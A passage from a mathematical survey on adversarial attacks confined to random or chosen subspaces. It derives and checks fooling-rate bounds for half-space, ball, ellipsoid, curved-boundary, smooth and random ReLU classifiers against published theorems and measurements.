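The table below compares the exact rates with the two bounds for d = 784 and k = 28. The half-space column is the earlier Gaussian example with a typical alignment.

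| Budget | Half-space, exact | Ball, exact | Ball, pointwise bound | Ball, bound with one cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 19% | 21% | 85% |
| 2.65 | 38% | 41% | 52% | nearly 100% |
| 5.3 | 68% | 52% | 84% | 100% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 53% | 100% | 100% |

The pointwise bound works well for small budgets but becomes useless as the budget grows. It uses a tangent plane to replace the ball with a half-space that contains it, and an attacker with enough budget can reach any half-space unless V is parallel to its boundary.

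The 53% depends heavily on k. For d = 150,528, an attacker with a single direction can fool the classifier on at most about 0.15% of the outside inputs, while an attacker with 1% of the directions can fool it on 99.4%. But these inputs all lie very close to the sphere, and the attacker would need a larger share of the directions if they lay further out.

### Other shapes at unlimited budget

Gordon's escape theorem, from 1988, extends the unlimited-budget calculation to any shape. Larsen, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *How many degrees of freedom do we need to train deep networks*, apply it to random subspaces of a network's weights, but the geometry is the same for inputs. Let S be the set of directions, as unit vectors, in which an observer at x would see the region C. Its Gaussian width w(S) is the average, over standard Gaussian vectors g, of the largest value of g·s for s in S. If d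 − k is greater than w(S)², a random k-dimensional subspace through x misses C with probability at least

$$1-3.5\,\exp\!\Big(-\tfrac{1}{18}\Big(\tfrac{d-k}{\sqrt{d-k+1}}-w(S)\Big)^2\Big).$$

This half of the result doesn't need convexity. Conversely, if S is convex as a subset of the sphere, the subspace almost certainly meets C once k is well above d − w(S)².

For a ball of radius r whose centre is at distance R from x, w(S)² is about d·r²/R². The threshold value of k is then d(1 − r²/R²), which agrees with Pythagoras' theorem. With d = 784, k = 28 and R = 2r, a random subspace has at most about a 1 in 7,000 chance of containing any direction from x into the ball, by Gordon's bound.

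Measurements on a trained network look very different. In *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) used a network trained on the small colour photos of CIFAR-10 (d = 3,072). They drew a random subspace through a training image outside the target class and searched it, with no limit on the size of the change, for an image that the network assigns to the target class with high probability. For each of the ten classes, fewer than 72 dimensions were enough to bring that probability to 50%. If the target region were a ball, this would put the starting images within about 1.2% of a radius from its surface. A more natural reading is that, from an ordinary image, each class region fills almost as much of the view as a half-space would. Even if such a region were convex, its shape would give little of the protection that a ball gives.

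### Guo's lemma and the ellipsoid

Guo proved a lower bound for balls in Lemma 2.3 of the same thesis, for a random subspace and data with Gaussian-like concentration. According to Dohmatob and colleagues, their lower bound for smooth classifiers recovers this lemma exactly. For a ball, it reads

$$\mathbb{E}_V\,\mathrm{FR}(V;\varepsilon)\;\ge\;P\big(m_f(X)\le\alpha\varepsilon/2\;\big|\;X\in C'\big)-\delta\qquad\text{for }\varepsilon\le\alpha r,$$

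with the same α = √(k/d) − t and δ as in the half-space bound for a random V. The limit on ε is essential, and Dohmatob and colleagues themselves use the ball to show that they cannot drop it in general. In the Gaussian example, √(k/d)·r equals √k, the typical length of a, and a larger budget gains the attacker almost nothing.

At that budget, the formula would give 53% with t = 0 and δ left out, almost exactly the true rate. With the best positive t, the actual guarantee is about 9% for d = 784 and 37% for d = 150,528. The estimates are exact for half-spaces but not for balls, although Dohmatob and colleagues describe them in their appendix as exact for half-spaces and ellipsoids, which include balls. At a budget of 1 with d = 784, the true rate is 19%, while the lower bound is about 11% even with the typical alignment and no δ, and Theorem 4 gives 85%.

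An ellipsoid has the score f(x) = (xᵀBx − r²)/2, where B is a symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues. Its axes point along the eigenvectors of B, and a large eigenvalue means a short axis. Dohmatob and colleagues compute the quantities that the bounds need:

$$\nabla f(x)=Bx,\qquad m_f(x)=\frac{\max(x^\top Bx-r^2,\,0)}{2\,\|Bx\|},\qquad L=\lambda_{\max}(B).$$

The smoothness constant L limits how fast the gradient can change. Outside the ellipsoid, the gradient's length is at least r√λ_min(B). If B has a zero eigenvalue, as for an infinitely long cylinder, this bound is zero, but the smallest *nonzero* eigenvalue can replace λ_min(B).

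With Gaussian data, all subspaces of the same dimension are equally useful against a ball, but not against an ellipsoid. Suppose the ellipsoid is xᵀBx ≤ r², where d = 784 and B is diagonal, with 28 entries equal to 27 and the rest equal to 1. Set r² to the mean of xᵀBx, which is 1,512. Half of that mean comes from the 28 heavily weighted coordinates. An attacker who controls them can set them to zero, which reduces xᵀBx to about 756 and brings practically every outside input into the ellipsoid. This typically moves the input a distance of about 5.3. An attacker who controls 28 of the other coordinates can bring in at most about 11% of outside inputs.

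### Starting inside the convex region

If the attacker starts inside the ball and wants to get out, the probability that was an upper bound on the fooling rate becomes a lower bound. The score is now (r² − ‖x‖²)/2, which is concave and so lies on or below its tangent planes. This reverses the inequalities, so a step of length ε against the projected gradient succeeds whenever m_f(x) ≤ ‖Π_V η(x)‖ε.

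Every line through a point in the ball also leads out of it. For any unit vector u in V, the attacker can choose the sign that makes u·x at least zero, so that

$$\|x+\varepsilon u\|^2\;\ge\;\|x\|^2+\varepsilon^2 .$$

A budget of √(r² − ‖x‖²), which is at most r, is therefore enough to leave the ball along any line. In the example with d = 784 and k = 28, a budget of 5.3 can move about 96% of the inside inputs out of the ball, but only 52% of the outside inputs into it. The 2022 preprint by Dohmatob and colleagues has theorems on leaving general compact regions with one fixed vector.

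For a detector that accepts a ball of normal behaviour, making normal traffic look suspicious is thus much easier than making an attack look normal. This suits the defender, who usually worries more about missed attacks. Nelson and colleagues study both cases. They also allow the cost of changing some features to be infinite, which confines the attacker to a coordinate subspace. However, they assume that the attacker already knows one input that the detector accepts.

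### Which classifiers have a convex score

The proof of the upper bound uses only the tangent inequality, not the data distribution, the dimension or any randomness in V. The function f doesn't have to be convex everywhere, as long as the inequality holds at the inputs in question for every v in V of length at most ε. Finding one such v that takes the score below the tangent plane at an input shows that the inequality fails there, but testing any number of steps without finding one doesn't prove that it holds.

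Some detectors satisfy the condition by design. For example, a detector that thresholds a log-concave density has a convex score, the negative log-density. Ordinary image networks are not guaranteed to satisfy it, because their weights can have either sign and training does not encourage a convex score. If the boundary between two complementary regions is curved, at most one of them can be convex, so even for a network that satisfies the condition, the bound applies in only one direction.

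Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks*, built networks that satisfy this condition for tasks such as spam and malware detection, where attackers want to change the label in only one direction. The networks allow only nonnegative weights on the outputs of earlier layers, which makes the score convex. The paper uses the same tangent inequality, without a subspace, to prove that no perturbation shorter than the margin changes the label. An attacker confined to V would need a perturbation at least as long as the margin divided by the alignment.

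Fully convex networks reached high accuracy in telling handwritten 3s from 8s and in recognizing one family of malware. On CIFAR-10's cats and dogs, a convex network classified only 73.4% of its training images correctly. Yet Pfrommer and colleagues found that no cat image in the training set is a weighted average of the dog images, or vice versa, and proved that a convex network can therefore fit the training set perfectly. But fitting a finite set of images perfectly is a weak requirement in a high-dimensional space. They also proved that a convex network can fit even randomly labelled random points if there are no more points than dimensions.

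To classify the cats and dogs more accurately, they first passed each image through a fixed map that appends the absolute values of its centred pixels. The score is convex in the map's output but generally not in the image itself. Their guarantee against attackers who can use all d directions still holds, with a correction for how far the map can stretch distances. The sharper bound for attackers restricted to a subspace V does not carry over directly, because the map does not keep V flat.

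## Classifiers with smooth, curved boundaries

The decision regions of most image networks are not half-spaces or convex sets, so the exact formula and the tangent argument don't apply to them. Two theories cover such networks if their decision boundaries are close enough to flat. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard assume that the boundary curves only slightly, while Dohmatob and colleagues assume that the gradient of the score changes slowly as the input changes.

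### The shortest perturbation in a random subspace

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard compare two lengths at a single input x, rather than working with fooling rates. ρ(x) is the distance from x to the decision boundary, and ρ_V(x) is the length of the shortest perturbation in V that changes the label. For a linear classifier with two classes, ρ_V(x) is ρ(x) divided by the alignment, so for a random subspace it is usually near √(d/k)·ρ(x).

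Their theorem for linear classifiers limits how far the ratio can stray from √(d/k), for any number c of classes. For any τ between 0 and 1,

$$\sqrt{\zeta_1}\,\sqrt{d/k}\;\rho(x)\;\le\;\rho_V(x)\;\le\;\sqrt{\zeta_2}\,\sqrt{d/k}\;\rho(x)$$

with probability at least 1 − 2(c + 1)τ over the draw of V. The two constants are

$$\zeta_1=\Big(1+2\sqrt{\tfrac{\ln(1/\tau)}{k}}+\tfrac{2\ln(1/\tau)}{k}\Big)^{-1},\qquad \zeta_2=\Big(\max\big\{\tfrac1e\,\tau^{2/k},\;1-\sqrt{2(1-\tau^{2/k})}\big\}\Big)^{-1}.$$

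A smaller τ makes the inequalities more likely to hold but moves both constants further from 1. The constants approach 1 as k grows. Take a linear classifier with 1,000 classes, colour photographs with d = 150,528, and a random subspace whose dimension is 1% of d. With 95% probability, the shortest perturbation in the subspace is between 9.2 and 11.0 times as long as the shortest one overall. For a random line, the range is much wider. With τ = 0.05 it runs from 0.31√d to 33√d times ρ(x), and for two classes the theorem guarantees this range only with probability 70%.

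The attacker succeeds once the budget is large enough (right-hand inequality), and no attacker in V succeeds below a certain budget (left-hand inequality).

### Measuring curvature with balls

To extend the theorem to curved boundaries, *Robustness of classifiers* measures curvature by fitting balls into the decision regions. At each point on the boundary between two classes, it considers the largest ball on each side that touches the boundary there and otherwise lies entirely in that class's region. The infimum of the radii, over both sides and all boundary points, is R, and the curvature is κ = 1/R. A flat boundary has room for balls of any size on both sides, so κ = 0. A sphere of radius R has κ = 1/R, and so do several such spheres if they are far enough apart.

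Because the balls have to fit entirely inside the region, κ can be large even when the boundary is flat. The slab with the score f(x) = 1 − x₁² has two flat walls, but no ball with a radius above 1 fits between them, so κ = 1.

For two classes, the theorem requires

$$\kappa\,\rho(x)\;\le\;\frac{0.2}{\zeta_2}\cdot\frac kd .$$

With several classes, the same condition has to hold for the boundary between the class of x and each other class. Very distant classes are exempt, because an attacker in V will reach a nearer class first. Treating the pairs separately matters because even a linear classifier has sharp edges where three regions meet, and the curvature there is infinite. Under this condition,

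$$0.875\,\sqrt{\zeta_1}\,\sqrt{d/k}\;\rho(x)\;\le\;\rho_V(x)\;\le\;1.45\,\sqrt{\zeta_2}\,\sqrt{d/k}\;\rho(x)$$

with probability at least 1 − 4(c + 2)τ. For 1,000 classes and 1% of the directions of a colour photograph, the range at 95% probability is now 8.0 to 15.9 times ρ(x), compared with 9.2 to 11.0 for a linear classifier.

### How flat the boundary has to be

In terms of the radius, the condition is R ≥ 5ζ₂(d/k)ρ(x). With a quarter of the directions, the radius must be at least 20ζ₂ times the distance from the input to the boundary. With 1% of the directions, it must be at least 500ζ₂ times that distance, or about 600 times using the value of ζ₂ from the example above. For a single random direction in a colour photograph, the factor is about 750,000ζ₂, which is about 800 million when τ = 0.05.

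The requirement is so strict because an attacker in a small random subspace has to move a long way sideways. If the subspace has 1% of the input dimensions, reaching a flat boundary at distance ρ takes a step of about 10ρ, nearly all of it parallel to the boundary. If the boundary instead curves away like a sphere of radius R, it recedes by about (10ρ)²/(2R) over that step. For R = 500ρ, that is 0.1ρ, so the attacker has to go a little further.

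The proof derives one bound from a ball that lies inside the target region and touches the boundary at the point nearest to x. Any perturbation that reaches this ball is also in the target region, so it succeeds. A second ball, on x's side of the boundary, gives the opposite bound, because the attacker has to leave it before the label can change. The proof then compares each ball's surface with its tangent plane in a two-dimensional section.

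Solving the equation for a sphere directly shows how loose the theorem's constants are. With k/d = 0.01 and R = 500ρ, a step along the typical direction reaches a sphere that curves away from the input after 1.13 times the distance needed to reach a flat boundary, and a sphere that curves around the input after 0.92 times that distance. The theorem's bounds are 1.45 and 0.875. If R falls below about 200ρ, the typical subspace misses the sphere that curves away, which agrees with the earlier calculation for balls. The theorem's requirement of 500ρ is therefore only 2.5 times the true threshold for a target of this shape.

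For other shapes, the condition can be far stricter than necessary. In the slab with k/d = 1/16, it covers only the 1.25% of inputs that lie within 0.0125 of a wall, even ignoring the constant. Yet for every input, the length of the shortest perturbation in V is the distance to the nearest wall divided by the alignment.

### From lengths to fooling rates

The theorem is about one input and a random V, whereas a fooling rate is about one V and a random input. Averaging over both connects them. Write F(ε) for the fooling rate of an attacker who can use all d directions, which is the share of positive inputs within ε of the boundary. For two classes, if the curvature condition holds at every positive input within ε of the boundary, then

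$$F\Big(\frac{\varepsilon\sqrt{k/d}}{1.45\sqrt{\zeta_2}}\Big)-4\tau\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_V\,\mathrm{FR}(V;\varepsilon)\;\le\;F\Big(\frac{\varepsilon\sqrt{k/d}}{0.875\sqrt{\zeta_1}}\Big)+4\tau .$$

Inputs further than ε from the decision boundary are irrelevant because no attacker can fool the classifier on them. If the condition fails for some share of the nearer inputs, that share must be subtracted from the left side and added to the right.

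Suppose an unrestricted attacker fools the classifier on 40% of inputs with a budget of 0.69 and on 60% with a budget of 1.15. If we ignore ζ₁, ζ₂ and τ, an attacker limited to a random subspace with 1% of the dimensions and a budget of 10 fools it on roughly 40% to 60% of inputs on average. The bound depends on the true distances ρ(x), which nobody can compute exactly for a large network. An attack program gives only an upper bound on ρ(x), since a shorter perturbation may exist.

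### The test on image networks

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard tested the predicted factor of √(d/k) on four trained networks, including LeNet, a small early image network, and VGG-F and VGG-19, larger networks trained on ImageNet. For each network, they took 1,000 random samples and drew a new random subspace for every sample. They divided the length of the shortest perturbation they found in the subspace by the length of the shortest one they found overall, then multiplied the result by √(k/d). A value of 1 means that the ratio matches the prediction exactly.

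With a quarter of the directions, the averages were between 1.00 and 1.01. The table gives the results for k/d = 1/100, with standard deviations. The last column gives the calculated values for a two-class linear classifier.

| Network and images | Approximate k | Measured ratio | Linear, two classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 8 | 1.05 ± 0.34 | 1.11 ± 0.32 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 31 | 1.10 ± 0.19 | 1.02 ± 0.13 |
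| VGG-F, ImageNet | 1,505 | 1.04 ± 0.06 | 1.00 ± 0.02 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 1,505 | 1.04 ± 0.08 | 1.00 ± 0.02 |

On MNIST, nearly all of the spread comes from the randomness of an eight-dimensional subspace. The average is slightly below the linear value, possibly because the attacker can choose whichever of the nine other classes is easiest to reach. On ImageNet, the randomness of the subspace causes hardly any spread, so most of the observed spread of 0.06 and 0.08 must come from curvature, differences between classes or errors in the search.

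If the 4% excess came entirely from boundaries that curve away like spheres, their radius would be about 1,350 times the distance to the input, above the required 500. But the average could also be near 1 if boundaries curve strongly in opposite directions at different inputs. The search may also overestimate both lengths. The results therefore support the √(d/k) rule much more directly than they support the curvature condition behind it.

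As evidence for the condition, *Robustness of classifiers* plots cross-sections of the boundary. Each lies in the plane through an input that contains the shortest perturbation and one random direction. The curves were almost straight except at the corners where boundaries with different classes meet. With the curvature measured in one set of these cross-sections, the condition held even for k/d = 1/1,000. The paper doesn't estimate κ itself, because that is difficult in so many dimensions. A cross-section through a random direction is likely to miss sharp bends that occur in only a few directions.

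One demonstration used a subspace made up of combinations of shifted and resized copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", with about 660 dimensions for a colour photograph. A combination too faint to see changed the network's label to "pineapple". The theorem doesn't cover this subspace because it isn't random, but a subspace can evidently behave like a random one if its statistics are similar.

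### Scores with slowly changing gradients

Theorem 3 of Dohmatob and colleagues applies to any subspace, random or chosen, and its assumption is about the score function. For some constant L and all inputs x and x′,

$$\|\nabla f(x')-\nabla f(x)\|\;\le\;L\,\|x'-x\| .$$

Networks with bounded weights and smooth activation functions, such as the sigmoid or tanh, satisfy this condition for some L. Each step of the proof accounts for part of the final bound.

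Along a step v, the gradient can differ from its starting value by at most L times the distance travelled so far. Adding up these differences along the step gives

$$\big|f(x+v)-f(x)-\nabla f(x)\cdot v\big|\;\le\;\tfrac L2\|v\|^2 .$$

Now let the attacker take a step of length s against the projected gradient Π_V∇f(x). Write p for the length of this projection, which is the alignment times the length of the gradient. The inequality becomes

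$$f(x+v)\;\le\;f(x)-p\,s+\tfrac L2 s^2 .$$

The right-hand side is a parabola in s. It falls until s = p/L, where its value is f(x) − p²/(2L), and then rises again. If f(x) ≤ p²/(2L), it reaches zero, so the attacker is certain to succeed with a step of length

$$s=\frac{p-\sqrt{p^2-2Lf(x)}}{L}=\frac{2f(x)}{p+\sqrt{p^2-2Lf(x)}} .$$

Dohmatob and colleagues then drop the square root from the last denominator. This can only make the fraction larger, so a step of 2f(x)/p is also long enough. Since f(x)/p is the margin divided by the alignment, the attack succeeds if the parabola reaches zero and the margin is at most half the alignment times ε.

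The second requirement is where the strong-gradient condition comes in. It assumes that ‖∇f(x)‖ ≥ β for all but a share γ of the positive inputs. If the alignment is at least α, then p is at least αβ, and the parabola keeps falling for a distance of at least αβ/L. For budgets up to that distance, any input that meets the margin requirement also has a parabola that reaches zero. The theorem is therefore

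$$\mathbb{E}_V\,\mathrm{FR}(V;\varepsilon)\;\ge\;P\big(m_f(X)\le\alpha\varepsilon/2\;\big|\;X\in C'\big)-\delta-\gamma\qquad\text{for }\varepsilon\le\alpha\beta/L .$$

The subspace can be fixed, in which case no averaging is needed. For budgets above αβ/L, the guarantee stays at its value for ε = αβ/L, because a larger budget can't lower the fooling rate. Another part of the theorem doesn't use β and applies the requirement at each input separately.

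An attacker who can move in any direction doesn't need the constant L. If the gradient has length at least β throughout the positive region, following it leads to the boundary within a distance of f(x)/β, as Dohmatob and colleagues show in their Theorem 2. In a subspace V, the gradient could become orthogonal to V before the attacker reaches the boundary, and then no direction in V would lower f to first order. The constant L limits how quickly this can happen, so the gradient has to be large only at the starting point. By contrast, *The Signed Geometry of One-Shot Recourse* (2026) derives a curvature bound on the distance to the boundary by assuming a minimum gradient throughout a ball around the input, which it describes as a strong assumption.

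The factor of 2 is a cost of simplifying the formula. For L = 0 the score is linear and the required step is f(x)/p, but the theorem guarantees success only from 2f(x)/p. Dohmatob and colleagues present their result for linear classifiers as a special case of Theorem 3, which is true only up to this factor. Keeping the whole parabola avoids the loss and gives, for the same budgets,

$$\mathbb{E}_V\,\mathrm{FR}(V;\varepsilon)\;\ge\;P\Big(m_f(X)\le\alpha\varepsilon-\frac{L\varepsilon^2}{2\beta}\;\Big|\;X\in C'\Big)-\delta-\gamma .$$

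At the largest permitted budget, the subtracted term is half of αε, so the two versions agree. At a tenth of that budget, the term is only 5% of αε.

### A matching upper bound

The quadratic inequality also limits how far the score can *fall*, which gives an upper bound on the fooling rate. The bound is not in the paper by Dohmatob and colleagues, but the derivation takes one line. For every v in V of length at most ε,

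$$f(x+v)\;\ge\;f(x)+\nabla f(x)\cdot v-\tfrac L2\|v\|^2\;\ge\;f(x)-\varepsilon\,\|\Pi_V\nabla f(x)\|-\tfrac L2\varepsilon^2 .$$

If the last expression is positive, no attacker in V can succeed with that budget. Therefore

$$\mathrm{FR}(V;\varepsilon)\;\le\;P\Big(f(X)\le\varepsilon\,\|\Pi_V\nabla f(X)\|+\tfrac L2\varepsilon^2\;\Big|\;X\in C'\Big).$$

The bound holds for each subspace, not just on average. It doesn't require a minimum gradient or convexity, and if the score is convex, the term with L disappears. When V is orthogonal to the gradient, the attacker still needs a budget of at least √(2f(x)/L). This minimum can't be improved in general. For example, the score 1 + x₂ − x₁² has L = 2, so at the origin the formula gives a minimum budget of 1 along the first axis, and a step of length 1 along that axis succeeds.

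Both halves of the argument are already in the literature for attackers who can use every direction. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (2018) bounds the smallest successful perturbation from above and below using the gradient and curvature of the loss. *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) derives certificates from bounds on the eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab, 2024) gives the closed formulas for both halves. For an attacker confined to V, the gradient projected onto V replaces the full gradient in these formulas.

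For example, if an input has f(x) = 0.5, a gradient of length 1, an alignment of 0.2 and L = 0.02, the linear estimate of the smallest successful budget is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The upper bound rules out success below a budget of about 2.25, where 0.2ε + 0.01ε² reaches 0.5. The full parabola guarantees success from about 2.93, where 0.2ε − 0.01ε² reaches 0.5. The smallest successful budget therefore lies between 2.25 and 2.93, but the simplified theorem guarantees success only for budgets of at least 5.

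The next table repeats the calculation for other values of L:

| L | No attack in V succeeds below | Success guaranteed from | Guaranteed by the simplified theorem from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 5 |
| 0.01 | 2.36 | 2.68 | 5 |
| 0.02 | 2.25 | 2.93 | 5 |
| 0.04 | 2.07 | 5.00 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 1.74 | never | never |
| 1 | 0.82 | never | never |

The guarantee for the attacker disappears abruptly once L exceeds p²/(2f(x)), which is 0.04 here, whereas the limit on the attacker weakens gradually as L grows. Much of the remaining uncertainty comes from not knowing the sign of the curvature, since a bound that uses only L has to allow for both signs. The required budget is below 2.5 if the score bends downwards along the attacker's path and above 2.5 if it bends upwards.

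The two theories have nearly the same conditions. The parabola reaches zero only if the margin times L/β is at most α²/2, and for a random subspace α² is about k/d. *Robustness of classifiers* requires the distance times the curvature κ to be at most 0.2·k/d, before the constant. L/β corresponds to κ because the boundary's curvature at a point is at most L divided by the length of the gradient there. At k/d = 0.01, β/L has to be at least 200 times the margin, the same factor at which a random subspace begins to miss a ball.

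### How large L is for real networks

The strongest objection to both theories is that nobody knows L or κ for a large network, and both could be huge. In networks with ReLU activations, which replace negative numbers with zero, the gradient jumps wherever an activation switches on or off, so no constant L can limit its rate of change. Theory also gives reasons to expect strong curvature in smooth networks. *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (2016) analyses deep networks with random weights and finds that the largest curvature of the decision boundary can grow exponentially with depth.

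L is hard to interpret without the size of the gradient, because doubling the classifier's score doubles both. *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2022) therefore divides the size of the Hessian at an input by the length of the gradient there, which gives a local version of L/β. Robust networks tend to have small gradients and therefore small Hessians, so a small Hessian alone doesn't show that a network is closer to linear. Measuring the ratio at many inputs gives a good idea of its typical values but cannot prove an upper limit on L.

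Entesari and colleagues compute a provable limit layer by layer. If h consists of a first stage g followed by a second stage q, and Lip denotes the most by which a stage can stretch distances, then

$$L_h\;\le\;L_g\,\mathrm{Lip}(q)+L_q\,\mathrm{Lip}(g)^2 .$$

The stretching factors multiply from layer to layer, so the limit can become very large even if the network is fairly flat near the data. For two networks trained in the usual way on CIFAR-10, with accuracies of 80% and 62%, the limit certified 0% of the test images against perturbations of length 36/255, or about 0.14. When Entesari and colleagues penalized the limit during training, the certified shares rose to 50% and 52%. The first network's accuracy fell to 61%, while the second's stayed at 62%.

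Both halves of the argument together bound the fooling rate of another network trained with this penalty. The network classified 56.19% of the 10,000 test images correctly. The lower bound on the required budget proved that 47.16% of all images were safe at 36/255. The guarantee for the attacker proved that 6.45% of all images could be fooled, without the need to run an attack. The fooling rate among correctly classified images is therefore between 11.5% and 16.1%, and a projected gradient descent attack reached 13.8%.

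These figures are for an attacker who can use all 3,072 dimensions. In a random subspace with 1% as many dimensions, the projected gradient is about ten times shorter, which makes the condition L ≤ p²/(2f(x)) about a hundred times stricter. So a network flat enough to meet the condition in the whole space may miss it by a wide margin in a small subspace. The upper bound on the attacker's success does not require this condition, so it still holds.

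Entesari and colleagues also use a less restrictive constant, which limits how much the gradient can differ between the input x and other points, rather than between any two points. Both the lower and the upper bound on the fooling rate still hold with this constant, because their proofs compare the gradient only with its value at x.

### Flat in most directions

*Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017) measures how the boundaries of two trained networks curve near natural images along a set of orthogonal directions. The large majority of these principal curvatures were close to zero, and the boundaries bent noticeably in only a few directions, some of which many images share. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) reports that moving an image along the flat directions hardly changes any of the class scores, even over long distances.

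A few curved directions can make L and κ large, but they needn't affect a random subspace much. An attacker in V notices only changes in the part of the gradient that lies in V, along steps that also lie in V. The constant L can therefore be replaced by a smaller one, L_V, defined by

$$\|\Pi_V(\nabla f(x+v)-\nabla f(x))\|\;\le\;L_V\,\|v\|\qquad\text{for all }v\in V .$$

The quadratic inequality still holds for every step in V, so both bounds hold with L_V in place of L. Suppose the score curves along only one fixed direction u, with strength L. For a random V, a step in V has a component along u of at most about √(k/d) times its length, and about the same fraction of the resulting change in the gradient lies in V. This makes L_V about L·k/d. The square of the projected gradient shrinks by the same factor, so the condition for the guarantee is no stricter in the subspace than in the whole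 space.

The slab bends along a single direction, and using L_V instead of L gives much tighter bounds for it. In the earlier example with 49 of 784 directions, an alignment of 1/4 and a budget of 0.5 give a true fooling rate of 12.5%. The bounds place this rate between 3% and 25% with L = 2, and between 11% and 12.5% with L_V = 1/8.

If the score bends equally strongly in all directions, L_V is no smaller than L, and the original condition applies. For a real network, how L_V compares with L depends on how many directions are curved and how strongly. Paiton and colleagues measured this at boundary points around 50 CIFAR-10 images, for a 50-layer network with smooth activations. Curvature was markedly smaller within random subspaces than within subspaces made of the shortest orthogonal perturbations. They also found that earlier work on boundary curvature had used inaccurate formulas, so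 the general pattern in the older measurements is more reliable than the exact values.

In the same experiments, boundaries near the images bent towards the input in some directions and away from it in others. For the network trained in the ordinary way, they tended to bend away on average. This would make perturbations in random subspaces slightly longer than √(d/k) predicts, as Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard found for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, although with different networks. Adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data, made the boundary flatter. It had less effect in random subspaces, where the boundary was already less curved.

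These measurements describe the boundary at individual points, but the theorems require a limit that holds along the attacker's whole path or throughout a ball hundreds of times larger than the distance to the boundary. A path ten times longer than the shortest perturbation can reach unsampled parts of the boundary. Sampling more points can show that L_V or κ is larger than assumed, but can't prove that either is small enough.

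## ReLU networks with random or barely trained weights

Neither theory of smooth boundaries covers networks with ReLU activations, because their gradient jumps. But in a wide network, with thousands of neurons (units with one activation each) per layer, the jump is small when a single neuron switches on or off. Dohmatob and colleagues therefore limit the total change in the gradient. They assume that there are a radius R and a number θ such that, at every input x,

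$$\|\nabla f(x+v)-\nabla f(x)\|\;\le\;\theta\qquad\text{whenever }\|v\|\le R .$$

A linear score satisfies this with θ = 0 and R = ∞.

### A bound for nearly constant gradients

If the gradient never differs from its starting value by more than θ along a step v, the score differs from its linear approximation by at most θ‖v‖. Let the attacker take a step of length s ≤ R against the projected gradient, whose length is p. Then

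$$f(x+v)\;\le\;f(x)-(p-\theta)\,s .$$

The right-hand side is a straight line in s, where the smooth case had a parabola. If p is greater than θ, the score reaches zero by s = f(x)/(p − θ) at the latest. Dividing the numerator and denominator by the length of the gradient turns f(x) into the margin and p into the alignment. If the alignment is at least α and the gradient has length at least β, the required step is at most m_f(x)/(α − θ/β). This gives Theorem 5 of the published paper. For α > θ/β and budgets up to R,

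$$\mathbb{E}_V\,\mathrm{FR}(V;\varepsilon)\;\ge\;P\big(m_f(X)\le(\alpha-\theta/\beta)\,\varepsilon\;\big|\;X\in C'\big)-\delta-\gamma ,$$

where δ and γ are again the shares of inputs with too little alignment and too small a gradient. The difference α − θ/β is the effective alignment. For a linear score it equals α, so this theorem doesn't lose the factor of 2 that the theorem for smooth scores does.

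The 2022 preprint by Dohmatob and colleagues has 1 − θ/(αβ) instead of α − θ/β. That can't be right, because for a linear classifier the preprint's expression equals 1 no matter how poorly the subspace is aligned.

The same estimate also limits the attacker, although the paper does not derive this. No step in V of length ε ≤ R can lower the score by more than (p + θ)ε, so

$$\mathrm{FR}(V;\varepsilon)\;\le\;P\big(f(X)\le(\|\Pi_V\nabla f(X)\|+\theta)\,\varepsilon\;\big|\;X\in C'\big).$$

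For an input with margin 1, alignment 0.5 and θ equal to a tenth of the gradient's length, the smallest budget that lets the attack succeed is between 1/0.6 ≈ 1.7 and 1/0.4 = 2.5, if R is at least 2.5.

### Random weights and small margins

The premise is easiest to check for networks with random weights. If the weight vector w of a linear score w·x points in a random direction in a space with many dimensions d, it is nearly orthogonal to any fixed input x, and |w·x| is typically about ‖w‖‖x‖/√d. The distance from x to the decision boundary is then about ‖x‖/√d, so a perturbation √d times shorter than the input is usually enough to change the label.

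Daniely and Shacham extended this to random ReLU networks in 2020, on the condition that each layer is much narrower than the one before. In 2021, Bubeck and colleagues proved it for networks with one hidden layer (a layer between the input and the output), and needed only a single gradient step. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, then covered any fixed number ℓ of hidden layers. Their networks have independent normal weights and no bias terms. For any fixed input x, with probability at least 1 − τ over the weights, one step along the gradient of length at most

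$$c\,\|x\|\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\tau)}{d}}$$

changes the sign of the score and leaves it at least as far from zero as before. The constant c grows exponentially with ℓ. The input dimension and all the widths must exceed a certain power of the logarithm of the largest of them.

Their proof also gives the distribution of the margin. Without bias terms, f(x) equals ∇f(x)·x, and the gradient of a random network at a fixed input points in a uniformly random direction at any depth. For an input of length √d, the margin is therefore distributed almost exactly like the absolute value of a standard normal variable, as in the Gaussian example for linear classifiers.

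How far the attacker can rely on this margin depends on θ. A fixed perturbation of length ε turns an input of length √d by an angle of about ε/√d, and the probability that a random neuron in the first layer switches is that angle divided by π. For d = 784 and ε = 1, about 1.1% of the neurons switch. In a very wide network with one hidden layer, the gradient is a sum of random contributions from the active half of the neurons, so it changes by about √(2 × 0.011), or 15% of its length. For d = 150,528, the change is about 4%. These figures are for a typical direction, and θ is larger because it has to cover the worst direction.

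The linear approximation fails in very deep random networks. Bartlett and colleagues showed that if a random network has at least d³ hidden layers of a suitable width, and d is large enough, its score has the same sign at every input of a given length with probability at least 90%. No perturbation shorter than the input can then change the label. Yet the margin at a fixed input has the same distribution as in a shallow network, and the gradient is just as long relative to the score, so the linear approximation predicts easy attacks. These attacks fail because the gradient changes so quickly from point to point that following it does not lead to the other class. This is a limiting case, since d³ is about 480 million layers for d = 784, but it shows that the fooling rate cannot be inferred from a small margin alone.

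### Training that barely moves the weights

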